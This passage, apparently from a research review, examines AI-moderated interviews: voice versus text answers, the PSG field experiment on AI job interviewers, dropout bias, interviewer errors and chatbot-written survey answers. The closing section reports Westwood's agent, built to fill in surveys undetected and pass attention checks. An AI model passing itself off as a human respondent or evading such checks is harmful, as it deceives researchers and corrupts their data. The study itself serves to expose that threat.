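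A plainer style may suit some subjects better. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) reports a pilot in which several participants thought a neutral AI interviewer was good for discussing racism and discrimination, while others preferred a traditional interview. The pilot relied on what people said they liked.

### Voice and text

Whether respondents speak or type also affects at least the length of their answers. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 AI interviews in three groups, in which respondents spoke, typed or chose either. Spoken interviews contained 236% more words than typed ones and produced 28% more thematic codes, which are labels for the topics in an answer. The group with a choice fell in between. Valli is head of research at Glaut, whose platform ran the interviews, according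 to the speaker's biography for *Static Online Surveys vs AI-Moderated Interviews*.

Speech produced about 62% fewer codes per word, so the number of codes did not rise in proportion to the extra words. Voice interviews may still suit a researcher who wants to cover more themes and will accept a longer transcript, especially since software can transcribe them.

Respondents in all three groups gave similar ratings for their willingness to open up, but 55% said they would rather type, for comfort and privacy. A few people in the study of empathic chatbots also kept to text because they thought it was easier to reveal something by accident when speaking. Some of what people add when speaking may therefore be things they would have deleted before sending a typed answer.

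People's ratings of their own openness are a weak measure of what they reveal. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to AI models over five days, and some of the models had summaries of their earlier conversations. People may have revealed more pieces of personal information to those models, but their ratings of how much they disclosed didn't differ. Similar ratings for voice and text therefore don't establish that people revealed equally sensitive things in both.

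### Longer answers and honest answers

A nurse who types "yes, twice" when asked about unreported errors is more candid than one who talks for three minutes about how busy the ward was and admits nothing.

Counting admissions is better than counting words, but it can mislead too. Let p be the share of nurses who have failed to report an error, a the share of those nurses who admit it, and f the share of the others who wrongly say they have done it. The share who report an error in the interview is then

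R = pa + (1 − p)f

Suppose 30% of nurses have made an error (p = 0.3). On a form, 60% of them admit it and no other nurse reports one, so the reported rate, R, is 18%. Now suppose an AI interviewer asks, "Most people have let something slip, haven't they?" The same 60% admit their error, but 5% of the other nurses go along with the suggestion and falsely report one. R rises to 21.5%, although no more of the nurses who made an error have admitted it.

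False admissions of drug use or unreported errors are probably rare on a plain form, and survey researchers often assume that more admissions mean more honest answers. That assumption is less safe with an interviewer that can lead people toward an answer, and it hardly applies to job satisfaction, where either answer can be sincere. The hospital could check honesty better by comparing answers with an independent record, such as discrepancies in its medicine stocks. To protect the nurses, it could compare ward totals without identifying anyone.

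People can also reveal too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, found widespread oversharing. Some participants could revise their transcripts at the end, alone or with an AI's help. Revising with AI help reduced the amount of personally identifying information without harming data quality. Names and addresses rarely help the researcher and make a transcript riskier to store.

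### Reasons to hold back

How freely people speak depends partly on whom they are afraid of. Users of companion chatbots in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) felt safer because a bot has no connection to their friends and can't gossip. But the company that runs the bot may store the conversation or reuse it for another purpose.

For a nurse, the danger of speaking candidly is that the hospital will read the transcript. If the hospital runs the AI interviewer, the nurse avoids a human interviewer who might have disapproved, but a manager could still discipline the nurse for the answers. The same applies to an exit interview when the worker still needs a reference. A credible promise about who will see the answers could easily matter more than whether the interviewer is a human or an AI.

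Distrust of AI also varies from person to person. Mallory Durran of the British innovation agency Nesta told O'Connor that people suspicious of AI gave short answers, while others found it less judgmental than a person. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if some people are more candid with AI and others less. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people see AI systems as lacking accountability and moral responsibility, a perception that better technology may not change. Running a model on the researchers' own server, as Guven and colleagues did, can make people more candid only if they know about it.

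The lack of a human listener can be a disadvantage when an interview becomes distressing. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of empathy and inadequate crisis support among the possible harms of mental health chatbots. An AI interviewer can harm someone who candidly describes suicidal thoughts if it then just moves on to its next question.

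An AI interviewer can easily miss less dramatic discomfort. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares real respondents with simulated ones in AI interviews that touched on discrimination. Simulated respondents tended to say that they didn't want to go into detail, which prompted the interviewer to move on. Real people often complained only in the survey afterwards, so the AI had no signal to stop probing. Developers who test an interviewer only on simulated respondents may therefore overestimate how well it handles discomfort. A skip button like the one in Guven and colleagues' experiment lets people refuse without explaining why.

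## Field experiments in job interviews

Most participants in the experiments so far had little to lose by giving a poor answer. Job applicants have a strong reason to impress the interviewer, and an employer can later see who turned up for work and who stayed. The largest field experiment with an AI interviewer took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines for big American and European companies.

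Jabarian and Henkel ran the experiment from March to June 2025, with 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month. They randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups, whose unequal sizes the firm had chosen:

| Group | Applications | Interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 13,557 | A recruiter, by telephone or in person |
| AI interviewer | 40,103 | A voice AI called Anna AI, by telephone |
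| Choice | 13,396 | Whichever the applicant chose |

The recruiters had a guide with up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work, career goals and past jobs, and could tailor their follow-up questions. The AI used the same guide. At the start of each call, it told the applicant that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. Applicants who finished the interview took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

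### Offers, job starts and retention

Applicants in the AI group did better at every stage:

| Share of everyone assigned to the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Accepted an offer | 8.14% | 8.99% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, the AI group had 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a survey, only 15% of the firm's recruiters predicted more offers after AI interviews, and only 13% predicted better retention.

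The 17% is easy to misread because it compares everyone assigned to each group, including the large majority who never got a job. Among people who started work, about 82% in both groups were still there a month later (2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews and 626 of 763 after human ones). So the AI interviews led to more people starting, but those who started were no more likely to stay for a month. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, gives a 6% retention advantage among people who had accepted an offer and started the job. In the 2025 paper, that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

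The 2026 version of the paper adds productivity data, in which Jabarian and Henkel found no decline among workers hired after AI interviews. In a video for Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian says the retention advantage lasted up to four months. The headline results barely changed between versions. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned online summary of a January 2026 version, gives the retention gain as 18% instead of 17%.

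On 1 August 2025, after the study ended but before the August version of the paper came out, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the firm's Chief AI Economist and a renewed five-year research partnership that gives him access to more data. The paper discloses both. The firm supplied the data, but the researchers state that it had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered their study, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, in a public registry on 6 March 2025, the day before the first applications in the sample, and uploaded a corrected analysis plan on 25 March. Registration gives some protection against selective reporting. An independent analysis would be more reassuring, but in August 2025 the entry still listed no public data.

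### How the interviews ended

Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to classify transcripts from both kinds of interview:

| How the interview went | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 39% | 42% |
| Interviewer ended it because the applicant was unsuitable | 25% | 7% |
| Applicant was unavailable | 9% | 14% |
| Applicant was unresponsive or distracted | 7% | 12% |
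| Telephone problem | 10% | 11% |
| Applicant refused to talk to an AI | – | 5% |
| AI system failed | – | 7% |
| Other | 11% | 1% |

About one in eight AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI or the system broke down. The AI group still received more offers, even with these interviews included in the comparison.

Human recruiters ended a quarter of their interviews early because of a problem such as the applicant living too far away. The AI rarely did so. Ending early saves a recruiter time, but some of those applicants might have been suitable for another site or convinced the recruiter later in the call. Part of the AI's advantage may come from continuing interviews that a recruiter would have ended.

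### More consistent interviews or more generous recruiters

Jabarian and Henkel have a different explanation, which they call controlled variance. They think the AI conducts interviews more consistently than human recruiters do, but still adapts its questions to each applicant. For example, a recruiter might ask the morning's applicants about night shifts but forget to ask the late afternoon's, and then not know which of those later applicants would refuse to work at night. An AI that always asks about night shifts, but asks a former nurse and a school leaver different follow-up questions, makes the applicants easier to compare.

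The transcripts partly support this. The AI covered an average of 6.78 topics, compared with 5.53 for human recruiters. It also followed the interview guide more closely, according to figures summarized in *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*. The correlation for topic order was 0.53 for the AI and 0.33 for recruiters, and the similarity between the questions and the guide was 0.59 for the AI and 0.43 for recruiters.

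However, the AI's interviews varied in length. The median interview covered 9 topics but the average was only 6.78, so the shorter half must have averaged fewer than five. Many conversations never got going, but the AI seems to have been consistent in those that did.

Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so they may have scored those more generously. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre, they gave AI interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3 and their own interviews 1.90. The difference came entirely from more 2s and fewer 1s. Their written comments were also more often positive about AI interviews (31% against 24%). But applicants in the AI group did no better on the independent tests. Their analytical scores were about the same as the human group's, and their English scores were slightly lower (3.15 against 3.24 out of 6).

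Better information and generosity would both produce more offers, but they should have different effects on the quality of the people hired. Suppose applicants' suitability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a recruiter makes an offer when their best estimate of someone's suitability is above 1. Let R be the share of the variation in suitability that the recruiter's information explains. The recruiter's estimates then have a standard deviation of √R, and

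share of applicants who get an offer = 1 − Φ(1/√R)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If a better interview raises R from 0.4 to 0.5, the share getting offers rises from 5.7% to 7.9%. Most applicants are below the bar, so a recruiter who knows little about them turns nearly everyone down. Better information lets the recruiter recognize more of the good ones. The average suitability of people with offers also rises, from 1.27 to 1.32. A recruiter without better information could reach the same 7.9% by lowering the bar to 0.89, but average suitability would fall to 1.18.

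The results are more consistent with recruiters having better information than with recruiters having lowered their standards. Of the people who received an offer, 68% in the AI group started the job, compared with 65% in the human group. Before starting, they had to pass the client company's checks and attend training. Lower standards should have reduced the share who started, as well as later retention and productivity, but none of these fell.

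Recruiters relied less on AI interviews than on human ones, although they should have relied on them more if AI interviews were more informative. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview but only 7 after an AI one. After AI interviews, recruiters gave somewhat more weight to the English test. They may have distrusted what the AI collected, or remembered their own conversations better.

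Generosity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the experiment doesn't establish that consistency was the cause, because it didn't randomly vary how consistent the interviewer was. The two groups also differed in whether the person judging the interview had conducted it. A recruiter who has just finished a tedious 15-minute call may rate the applicant lower than someone listening to a recording would.

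The firm could test this by having a second recruiter judge some of the human interviews from recordings. If those interviews also received higher scores, the advantage would come from separating interviewing from judging, and a firm could get some of it without an AI. The second recruiter could also read transcripts with the interviewer's identity removed, although the AI's style might reveal which interviews it conducted.

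### What applicants thought

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, including 82% of those who applied remotely and 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre. They had a real job at stake, so their choices are better evidence than a survey about AI in general. But the choices don't show that applicants thought the AI was a better interviewer, because it was also available at any hour, including right after the invitation. The AI also called people who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

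Applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a human, in both English (3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6) and analytical skills (47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100). An employer could therefore treat the choice as a clue about ability. Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi modelled the consequences in a companion study, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes. If the employer ignores the choice, more applicants get jobs, including some who are a poor match. If the employer uses it, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random, even when they know their choice counts against them. Employers that offer a choice should probably hide what each applicant chose from whoever makes the hiring decision.

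Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly. Their average likelihood of recommending the firm to a friend, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. They found the AI less natural but no more stressful. Those who received an offer accepted it at similar rates (92% after AI interviews and 94% after human ones).

In the AI group, 3.30% of respondents said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but only 22 people in the human group reported discrimination. With ten fewer reports, the two rates would have been about the same. Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and those who felt mistreated may have been more or less likely to reply. The question also measures what applicants felt, which could differ from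 how fairly the recruiters decided.

A study of applicants also leaves out people who never applied. The firm's applicants learned only after expressing interest that an AI might interview them. *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports that some people with jobs now avoid such employers. These people can be selective, so an employer might lose experienced candidates without seeing the loss in its interview data.

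### Time and cost

The AI interviewed applicants sooner, but its interviews then waited longer for a recruiter's review. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter, though that difference could be due to chance. A firm that automates interviews without speeding up reviews may not save any time.

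The savings also depend on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimated when the AI would pay for itself with

break-even number of interviews = set-up cost / (cost of a human interview − cost of an AI interview)

They assumed a set-up cost of $10,000 and AI prices between $1.30 and $3.03 per interview. At Philippine wages, they estimated that a human interview costs $2.48, so the AI breaks even after about 8,475 interviews at the lowest price and never at the highest. At high-income wages, a human interview costs $6.37, and the AI breaks even after about 2,000 interviews at the lowest price. These are rough estimates rather than figures from the firm's accounts, but they suggest that an employer with a few dozen vacancies a year would save little on this kind of short screening interview.

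### An experiment on a recruitment platform

At PSG, the AI interview replaced one that applicants would have had anyway, but on a recruitment platform it can be an extra step that applicants may skip. *Better Together* (2025) reports that in a platform experiment with 36,862 applicants, the final-round pass rate was 20 percentage points higher with AI-assisted recruitment.

That is a big improvement for the people who conduct final interviews, because they waste less time on unsuitable candidates. But a pass rate counts only people who reached the final round, so it can rise while the number of good hires falls. Suppose a company invites 1,000 applicants to an AI interview, 250 complete it, 50 reach the final round and 25 pass. Without the AI, 100 out of another 1,000 applicants reach the final round and 30 pass. The AI process has a pass rate of 50% instead of 30%, but finds five fewer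 people to hire.

Dropout also changes which applicants remain. Those who skip the AI interview may include people who weren't serious about the job, whom an employer would be happy to lose, but also people with no quiet room, a poor internet connection or several better offers. An employer could find out by offering a human interview to a random sample of the dropouts. It should also compare the number of successful hires among everyone invited to each kind of interview, as Jabarian and Henkel did when they counted all the applicants in each group.

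### Asking the questions and scoring the answers

An AI can ask the questions in a job interview, score the answers, or do both. At PSG, the AI only asked the questions, so the results support letting an AI conduct a structured first interview for a high-volume job. They provide no evidence that an AI can decide whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) coded 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none showing that a system could safely make the final decision by itself.

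Experiments with recorded interviews are better suited to studying scoring, because no interviewer is present. The employer sends all applicants the same questions, and they film their answers. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes such a study by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and colleagues, with hundreds of online job seekers. Participants admitted to more exaggeration when they knew an AI would evaluate their videos than when they expected a human evaluator, and an analysis of the videos confirmed this. The commercial AI in the study scored exaggerators as high as people who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down.

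Applicants seem to have exaggerated because they didn't know what the AI was looking for and offered everything they could think of. When the researchers told one group that the system would analyze their facial expressions, sentiment and keywords, and rate qualities such as teamwork, that group was as authentic as people who expected a human evaluator. Employers often keep such criteria secret to stop applicants from gaming them, but in this experiment secrecy increased exaggeration. At PSG, the AI told applicants that a human would judge them, which may have discouraged exaggeration. An employer that also uses the AI to score applicants could lose that benefit.

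*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses a natural field experiment at Monash University to examine how recorded interviews and AI assessment affect applicants and employers. Each can change who gets hired. A recorded interview may put off people who dislike talking to a camera, whoever scores it, and an AI score can influence a decision even when a person makes it. Jabarian and Henkel cite earlier work by Avery and two of the same colleagues in which recruiters changed their assessments after seeing AI scores.

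Applicants also care about how an employer reaches its decision. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two screening systems, eight times each. They independently varied features such as the error rate, who had the authority to decide, and whether applicants could get an explanation, opt out or appeal. The results suggest that people value such procedures for more than correcting mistakes. If so, a more accurate AI won't satisfy applicants who can't challenge it.

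### Avatars that resemble the applicant

*Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) examined how an interviewer's appearance affects people's sense of fairness. In the study, 220 volunteers from the UK, Germany and the US answered four spoken questions in a simulated interview for a customer support job. The interviewer was an avatar driven by a language model, which replied in real time and could clarify its questions. The researchers randomly assigned people to an avatar that matched them in race and sex, in only one of these, or in neither.

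Most people trusted the avatar, but their trust fell if they didn't get the job. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews*, writes that the researchers expected the decision to feel fairer when the avatar resembled the applicant, but found that it felt less fair. Perhaps people expect more understanding from someone who looks like them and feel more let down by a rejection. An employer that matched avatars to applicants to seem fairer could therefore seem less fair, and it would have to record each applicant's race and sex.

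The result is less certain than the PSG findings because each of the four groups had only about 55 people and nobody lost a real job. It also doesn't show whether the decisions were fair, since applicants can feel badly treated by an unbiased system or be happy with one that gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

### Accents, disability and AI-written answers

No field experiment seems to have tested how AI interviewers affect applicants with different accents, applicants with disabilities or non-native speakers. The PSG study can't show these effects, although many of its applicants had probably learned English as a second language. They all applied in one country, for jobs that require fluent English, and Jabarian and Henkel describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one. The firm's English test measured reading and writing, so it can't show how well the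 system understood people's speech.

Speech recognition errors caused by an applicant's accent can affect both the AI's next question and the recruiter's judgment. The AI is probably also more likely to interrupt applicants who stammer or are searching for an English word. Applicants who stammer may have to choose between struggling through the AI interview and disclosing a disability to get a human interviewer. Guler and Zhu's 2026 review of disability and AI-mediated hiring, which Zhao and Wei cite, covers this dilemma.

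An average improvement could hide this kind of harm. Suppose that 8% of applicants with a strong accent and 10% of everyone else get an offer after human interviews, compared with 7% and 12% after AI interviews. If one applicant in ten has a strong accent, the overall offer rate rises from 9.8% to 11.5%, but the gap between the groups grows from 2 points to 5. To find such a gap, an employer would have to assign interviewers at random within each group and compare the effects. The employer could also have people check a sample of transcripts against the recordings to see whether the speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents.

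Applicants can also use AI, for instance to write answers that they read out during the call. This could undermine some of the evidence from the transcripts. In PSG's human interviews, applicants with a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences were more likely to get an offer, and a chatbot can easily supply both. Jabarian and Henkel list applicants who read from a script among the problems that an AI interviewer has to handle, but it is unclear how often this happens.

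The PSG design offers one way to look for secret chatbot use, because some applicants took the AI's call at home and others at a recruitment centre, where using a chatbot unnoticed is harder. If applicants sound much more fluent in AI interviews than in human ones at home, but not at the centre, some of the fluency may come from a chatbot. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because the human interviews at the centre were face to face instead of by telephone.

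Trying to spot AI-written answers by ear also risks rejecting real candidates. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports on a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. An applicant who speaks formal, carefully learned English could easily arouse that suspicion. Asking applicants for details of something they have done, then following up on an unexpected part of the answer, is a fairer check than judging how they sound.

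## Breakdowns, dropout and false respondents in the field

Job applicants have a reason to put up with a faulty interviewer, but people who take part in research for a small payment can easily leave. Researchers then analyse only those who stayed. Wuttke and colleagues lost almost half their participants, partly through dropout and partly through a mistake in matching records.

### From 1,039 people to 571 interviews

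In autumn 2025, the team recruited adults in Germany from two online panels, Prolific and Payback. Participants had an AI interview about immigration, answered a standard questionnaire on the same subject and then rated the experience. The team randomly assigned 1,039 people to a spoken interview, a text chat or a choice between the two.

| | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to this mode | 317 | 376 |
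| Chose this mode | 97 | 249 |
| Included in the analysis | 217 of 414 (52%) | 354 of 625 (57%) |

The biggest loss came from failures to match participants' questionnaires to their interviews, which affected about a quarter of participants, or roughly 260 people. Each person had to copy an ID number from the questionnaire into the interview window. A link that passes the number on automatically would prevent these failures.

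Most of the other 200 or so gave fewer than five replies, too few for the researchers to count as a real interview. This kind of dropout was highest among people assigned to voice. The two losses overlap somewhat, because someone who left before the interview began also had no interview record to match.

The distinction matters because a mistyped number probably has little to do with a person's opinion of immigration and mainly reduces precision, but someone who leaves because they don't want to discuss the topic aloud may well hold different views from someone who stays.

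Many people also had technical trouble. Of the excluded participants who answered a question about it, 31% reported major problems starting the interview, compared with 1% of those in the analysis, so the ratings of the interviewer come mostly from people for whom the software worked. In the voice interviews, 44% had at least minor difficulty giving answers, compared with 21% in the text chats.

### Good interviews, wrong result

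Dropout can bias a result even if every completed interview is honest and the interviewer never leads anyone. Let q be the share of a hospital's nurses who are satisfied with their schedule, a the share of satisfied nurses who finish the interview, and b the share of dissatisfied nurses who finish it. Then

share satisfied among completed interviews = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose the hospital invites 1,000 nurses, half of them satisfied. Dissatisfied nurses are more tired, so only 50% of them finish the interview, compared with 80% of satisfied nurses. The hospital gets 400 interviews with satisfied nurses and 250 with dissatisfied ones, so it concludes that 61.5% are satisfied when the true figure is 50%. Inviting more nurses would not correct this error if the completion rates stayed the same.

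If 65% of both groups had finished, the hospital would also have 650 interviews, but the result would be right. A completion rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the bias. If all 350 missing nurses were dissatisfied, the true share of satisfied nurses would be 40%, and if they were all satisfied, it would be 75%. For a yes-or-no question that split the 571 German respondents evenly, the same calculation gives a range of about 27% to 73% for everyone assigned. The extremes are very unlikely, particularly since so many people were missing because of an ID number.

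The German study's data could narrow this range. At least 318 of the excluded people reached the questions about technical problems, which came after the closed questions on immigration. Comparing their views on immigration with those of the 571 would show whether the two groups differ, and Wuttke and colleagues have made the data public.

Dropout also weakens the comparison between voice and text, because more people left one group than the other. Jabarian and Henkel avoided this problem in their hiring experiment by counting everyone assigned to each group, including those who dropped out.

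### Good ratings, but a preference for the questionnaire

People who finished a spoken interview said about twice as much as those who typed:

| | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per respondent | 609 | 300 |
| Median words per respondent | 556 | 222 |
| Average duration | 8.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Average words in the tenth reply | 42 | 16 |

Typed replies started longer, at around 52 words for the third reply, but shrank quickly. Spoken replies stayed at around 40 words for most of the interview. A researcher with two or three important questions could therefore use text and ask them first, while a long interview is better suited to speech. However, the two versions ran on different models and only the voice version let people interrupt, so the differences in the table may not be due to speaking and typing alone.

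Respondents rated the interviewer as polite, clear and motivating, and fewer than 1% reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour. They found the interview more engaging than the questionnaire and much better at capturing their views. Yet many said they would prefer the questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed, while people who had chosen voice strongly preferred the interview.

The most likely reason people preferred the questionnaire is that it took less effort. Someone can think an interview captured their views well and still not want to type for another 11 minutes. Some people assigned to voice would have preferred text, which may also have put them off the interview. In a study that needs the same people to return every year, the preference matters more than the ratings, because people who dislike the format may not come back. The preference for the questionnaire may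 also be stronger than measured, since many of the people who gave up weren't counted.

The interviews revealed things the questionnaire missed. On a scale from 1 (make immigration easier) to 11 (restrict it), supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and those of the pro-business FDP about 6.5. But social cohesion made up 19% of the topics SPD supporters raised and only 9% for FDP supporters. Wuttke and colleagues present these figures as an illustration rather than an estimate for each party's voters, which is sensible given the dropout.

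### What the interviewer does wrong

To see how a voice model interviews without much fine-tuning, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, gave one a short prompt and an outline. Their system, InterviewBot, talked to 15 students at an American university about their use of AI tools. The researchers then classified all 428 of its turns:

| What InterviewBot did | Share of turns |
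|---|---|
| Asked an open question from the outline | 30% |
| Only acknowledged the answer | 27% |
| Asked several questions at once | 15% |
| Restated what the student had said | 7% |
| Probed for an example or more detail | 5% |
| Changed the topic or did something else | 16% |

The system was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 66 of its 230 turns with questions contained more than one. Students often answered only the first, so the researcher lost information that the students might have been happy to give.

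Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system rarely probed. Their coding makes this less certain, because they counted a probe asked alongside another question as "several questions at once". Probes asked alone made up 9% of the turns with questions. If every turn with several questions also included a probe, the share containing probes would be 38%.

The system also cut some students off, left long silences and in one session ended the interview while the student was still engaged. The researchers could not step in, because they could steer the system only through the prompt and outline they had written beforehand.

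Five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. But one student said they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper". Students noticed the repeated praise, such as "wow, that's interesting", and took it as a sign that the system wasn't really listening. They were more convinced that it was listening when it rephrased their answers. This creates a dilemma for designers, because rephrasing an answer can also distort it.

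Trust depended on more than the conversation. Students thought AI suited scripted, routine interviews, but several saw it as a sign of indifference when the stakes were high. One said that an AI interview suggested a company "didn't have time to sit down". Nobody had mentioned hiring to them, so people may bring their feelings about automated job interviews into research interviews too. The sample was 15 mostly young students, so the study doesn't show how common these reactions are.

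### Interviews without a researcher

Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, left respondents to run the interview themselves. The researchers built two customized versions of ChatGPT and emailed links to software professionals and students in Brazil. Respondents talked to the interviewer through their own accounts, then pasted its summary of the conversation into a form.

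Of the 66 submissions, 61 had the expected structure. Three contained excerpts from the conversation, one contained loose answers, and one contained only ChatGPT's offer to organize some content. Two more were about a different topic from the one the respondent had selected on the form. The researchers probably caused some of the confusion by asking for a "transcript" on the form when the interviewer produced a summary.

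The researchers didn't collect the full conversations, so they can't tell whether the summaries left things out or got them wrong. One respondent reported that the system had treated a cough as an answer. A researcher with a full recording could find and remove such a mistake, but in a summary it may look like something the person said.

About 91% of respondents rated the experience positively and 89% would do it again, but only 20% said follow-up questions had helped them give more detail, and 29% found the questions too generic. The researchers didn't record how many people they invited or how many started, so the dropout rate is unknown. The respondents could be nearly everyone who tried the interview or a small minority patient enough to finish it.

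### Hanging up on an AI

In a telephone trial in April 2025, Leybzon and colleagues' system called 104 members of a panel run by the American survey company SSRS. All had chosen to take surveys by telephone, and none had opted out of automated ones.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Called | 104 |
| Picked up | 70 |
| Answered at least one question | 41 |
| Finished | 30 |

The other 29 who picked up ended the call during the introduction, in which the system said it was an AI. Only 43% of the people who picked up finished, and 86% of those who did rated the experience as neutral or better. The system's developers were among the study's authors.

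In an earlier round in March, 32% of those who started had finished, compared with 73% in April. Between the two rounds, the developers reduced delays, removed a stutter from the voice and improved speech recognition, which had made mistakes on uncommon words. They also stopped the system from choosing an option for people who gave ambiguous answers.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because some people in April got 46 questions instead of 123. Among those who got the long version, 57% finished. Both rounds of calls also went to the same 104 people, so anyone annoyed by the March call could ignore the one in April.

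Some respondents gave the same answer to a whole series of questions without listening to the end. A trained human interviewer might have stopped the survey, but the system had no way to detect this.

Voice systems have become faster since then. Wuttke and colleagues used a speech model from August 2025, and after they adjusted its timing, most respondents felt they had about the right amount of time to answer. InterviewBot ran on a preview model from June 2025, so its silences and interruptions are a poor guide to current systems.

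Transcription accuracy is harder to judge. Research cited by Tirumala and colleagues estimated that live transcription gets about 10.9% of words wrong, compared with about 5% for the best systems overall. In an answer set of 609 words, that would be about 66 wrong words instead of 30. Researchers can transcribe a recording again later to correct the data, but they can't change the follow-up questions the AI based on the first transcript. Wuttke and colleagues stored transcripts but no audio, so they can't retranscribe their interviews.

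### A new model with an old prompt

Faster and more capable models don't automatically interview better. Wuttke and colleagues kept GPT-4o because GPT-5, released shortly before their fieldwork, did badly with the same prompt. GPT-5 may not be a worse interviewer, because the team had adjusted the prompt to suit GPT-4o and might have found one that suited GPT-5 with more time.

Before the main study, members of the German team posed as difficult respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview, and checked the AI's behaviour against a list. These tests are worth repeating with the same list whenever the model changes, which a researcher can do in a day or so.

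A longer prompt may not be enough to make a model follow interviewing rules. Wuttke and colleagues randomly gave the interviewer either a short prompt or one with detailed rules on neutrality and probing, and found no significant effect on the outcomes they reported. They didn't check whether the interviewer behaved differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest having software check each question against the rules before the interviewer asks it, although this could add to the delays.

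Gheyi and colleagues couldn't control or record which model each respondent used. If one person got duller questions than another, the cause could have been the model, the prompt or the conversation.

### Pasted answers

A completed interview may also contain answers that the respondent didn't write. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026) distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own panel accounts without human involvement. Using a chatbot is by far the easiest of the three, and there is good evidence that people do it.

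How often participants use AI to answer surveys depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025 and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These are estimates, because the researchers had no independent record of who had used a chatbot.

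Fifty people on Prolific were asked not to use AI, and none showed signs of doing so. But AI use on Prolific was already so low that a group of 50 is too small to show whether the request made a difference. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but made the answers worse, possibly because people who don't want to write an answer type a careless one instead.

Xu and Malkin also cite an online survey in which 34% of participants admitted using AI, and an estimate that about 21% of focus-group participants used words that looked suspiciously like AI text. AI interviews may be more vulnerable to this than ordinary surveys, because people mostly use chatbots to answer open questions and AI interviews contain little else.

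Researchers often try to recognize AI answers by their style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online reported seeing AI-written ones. Most of the 44 relied on style to identify them, and only five used automated detectors. About 14% had kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

AI-text detectors aren't a reliable solution, because they provide probabilities rather than proof, as *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns. Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, are meant to catch people who aren't reading, but a chatbot processes every question. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), suspicious responses could pass both attention checks and checks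 for consistent personal details.

### Automated respondents

AI agents can complete a whole survey in a browser. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one to show that a coherent answer no longer proves a person wrote it. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026).

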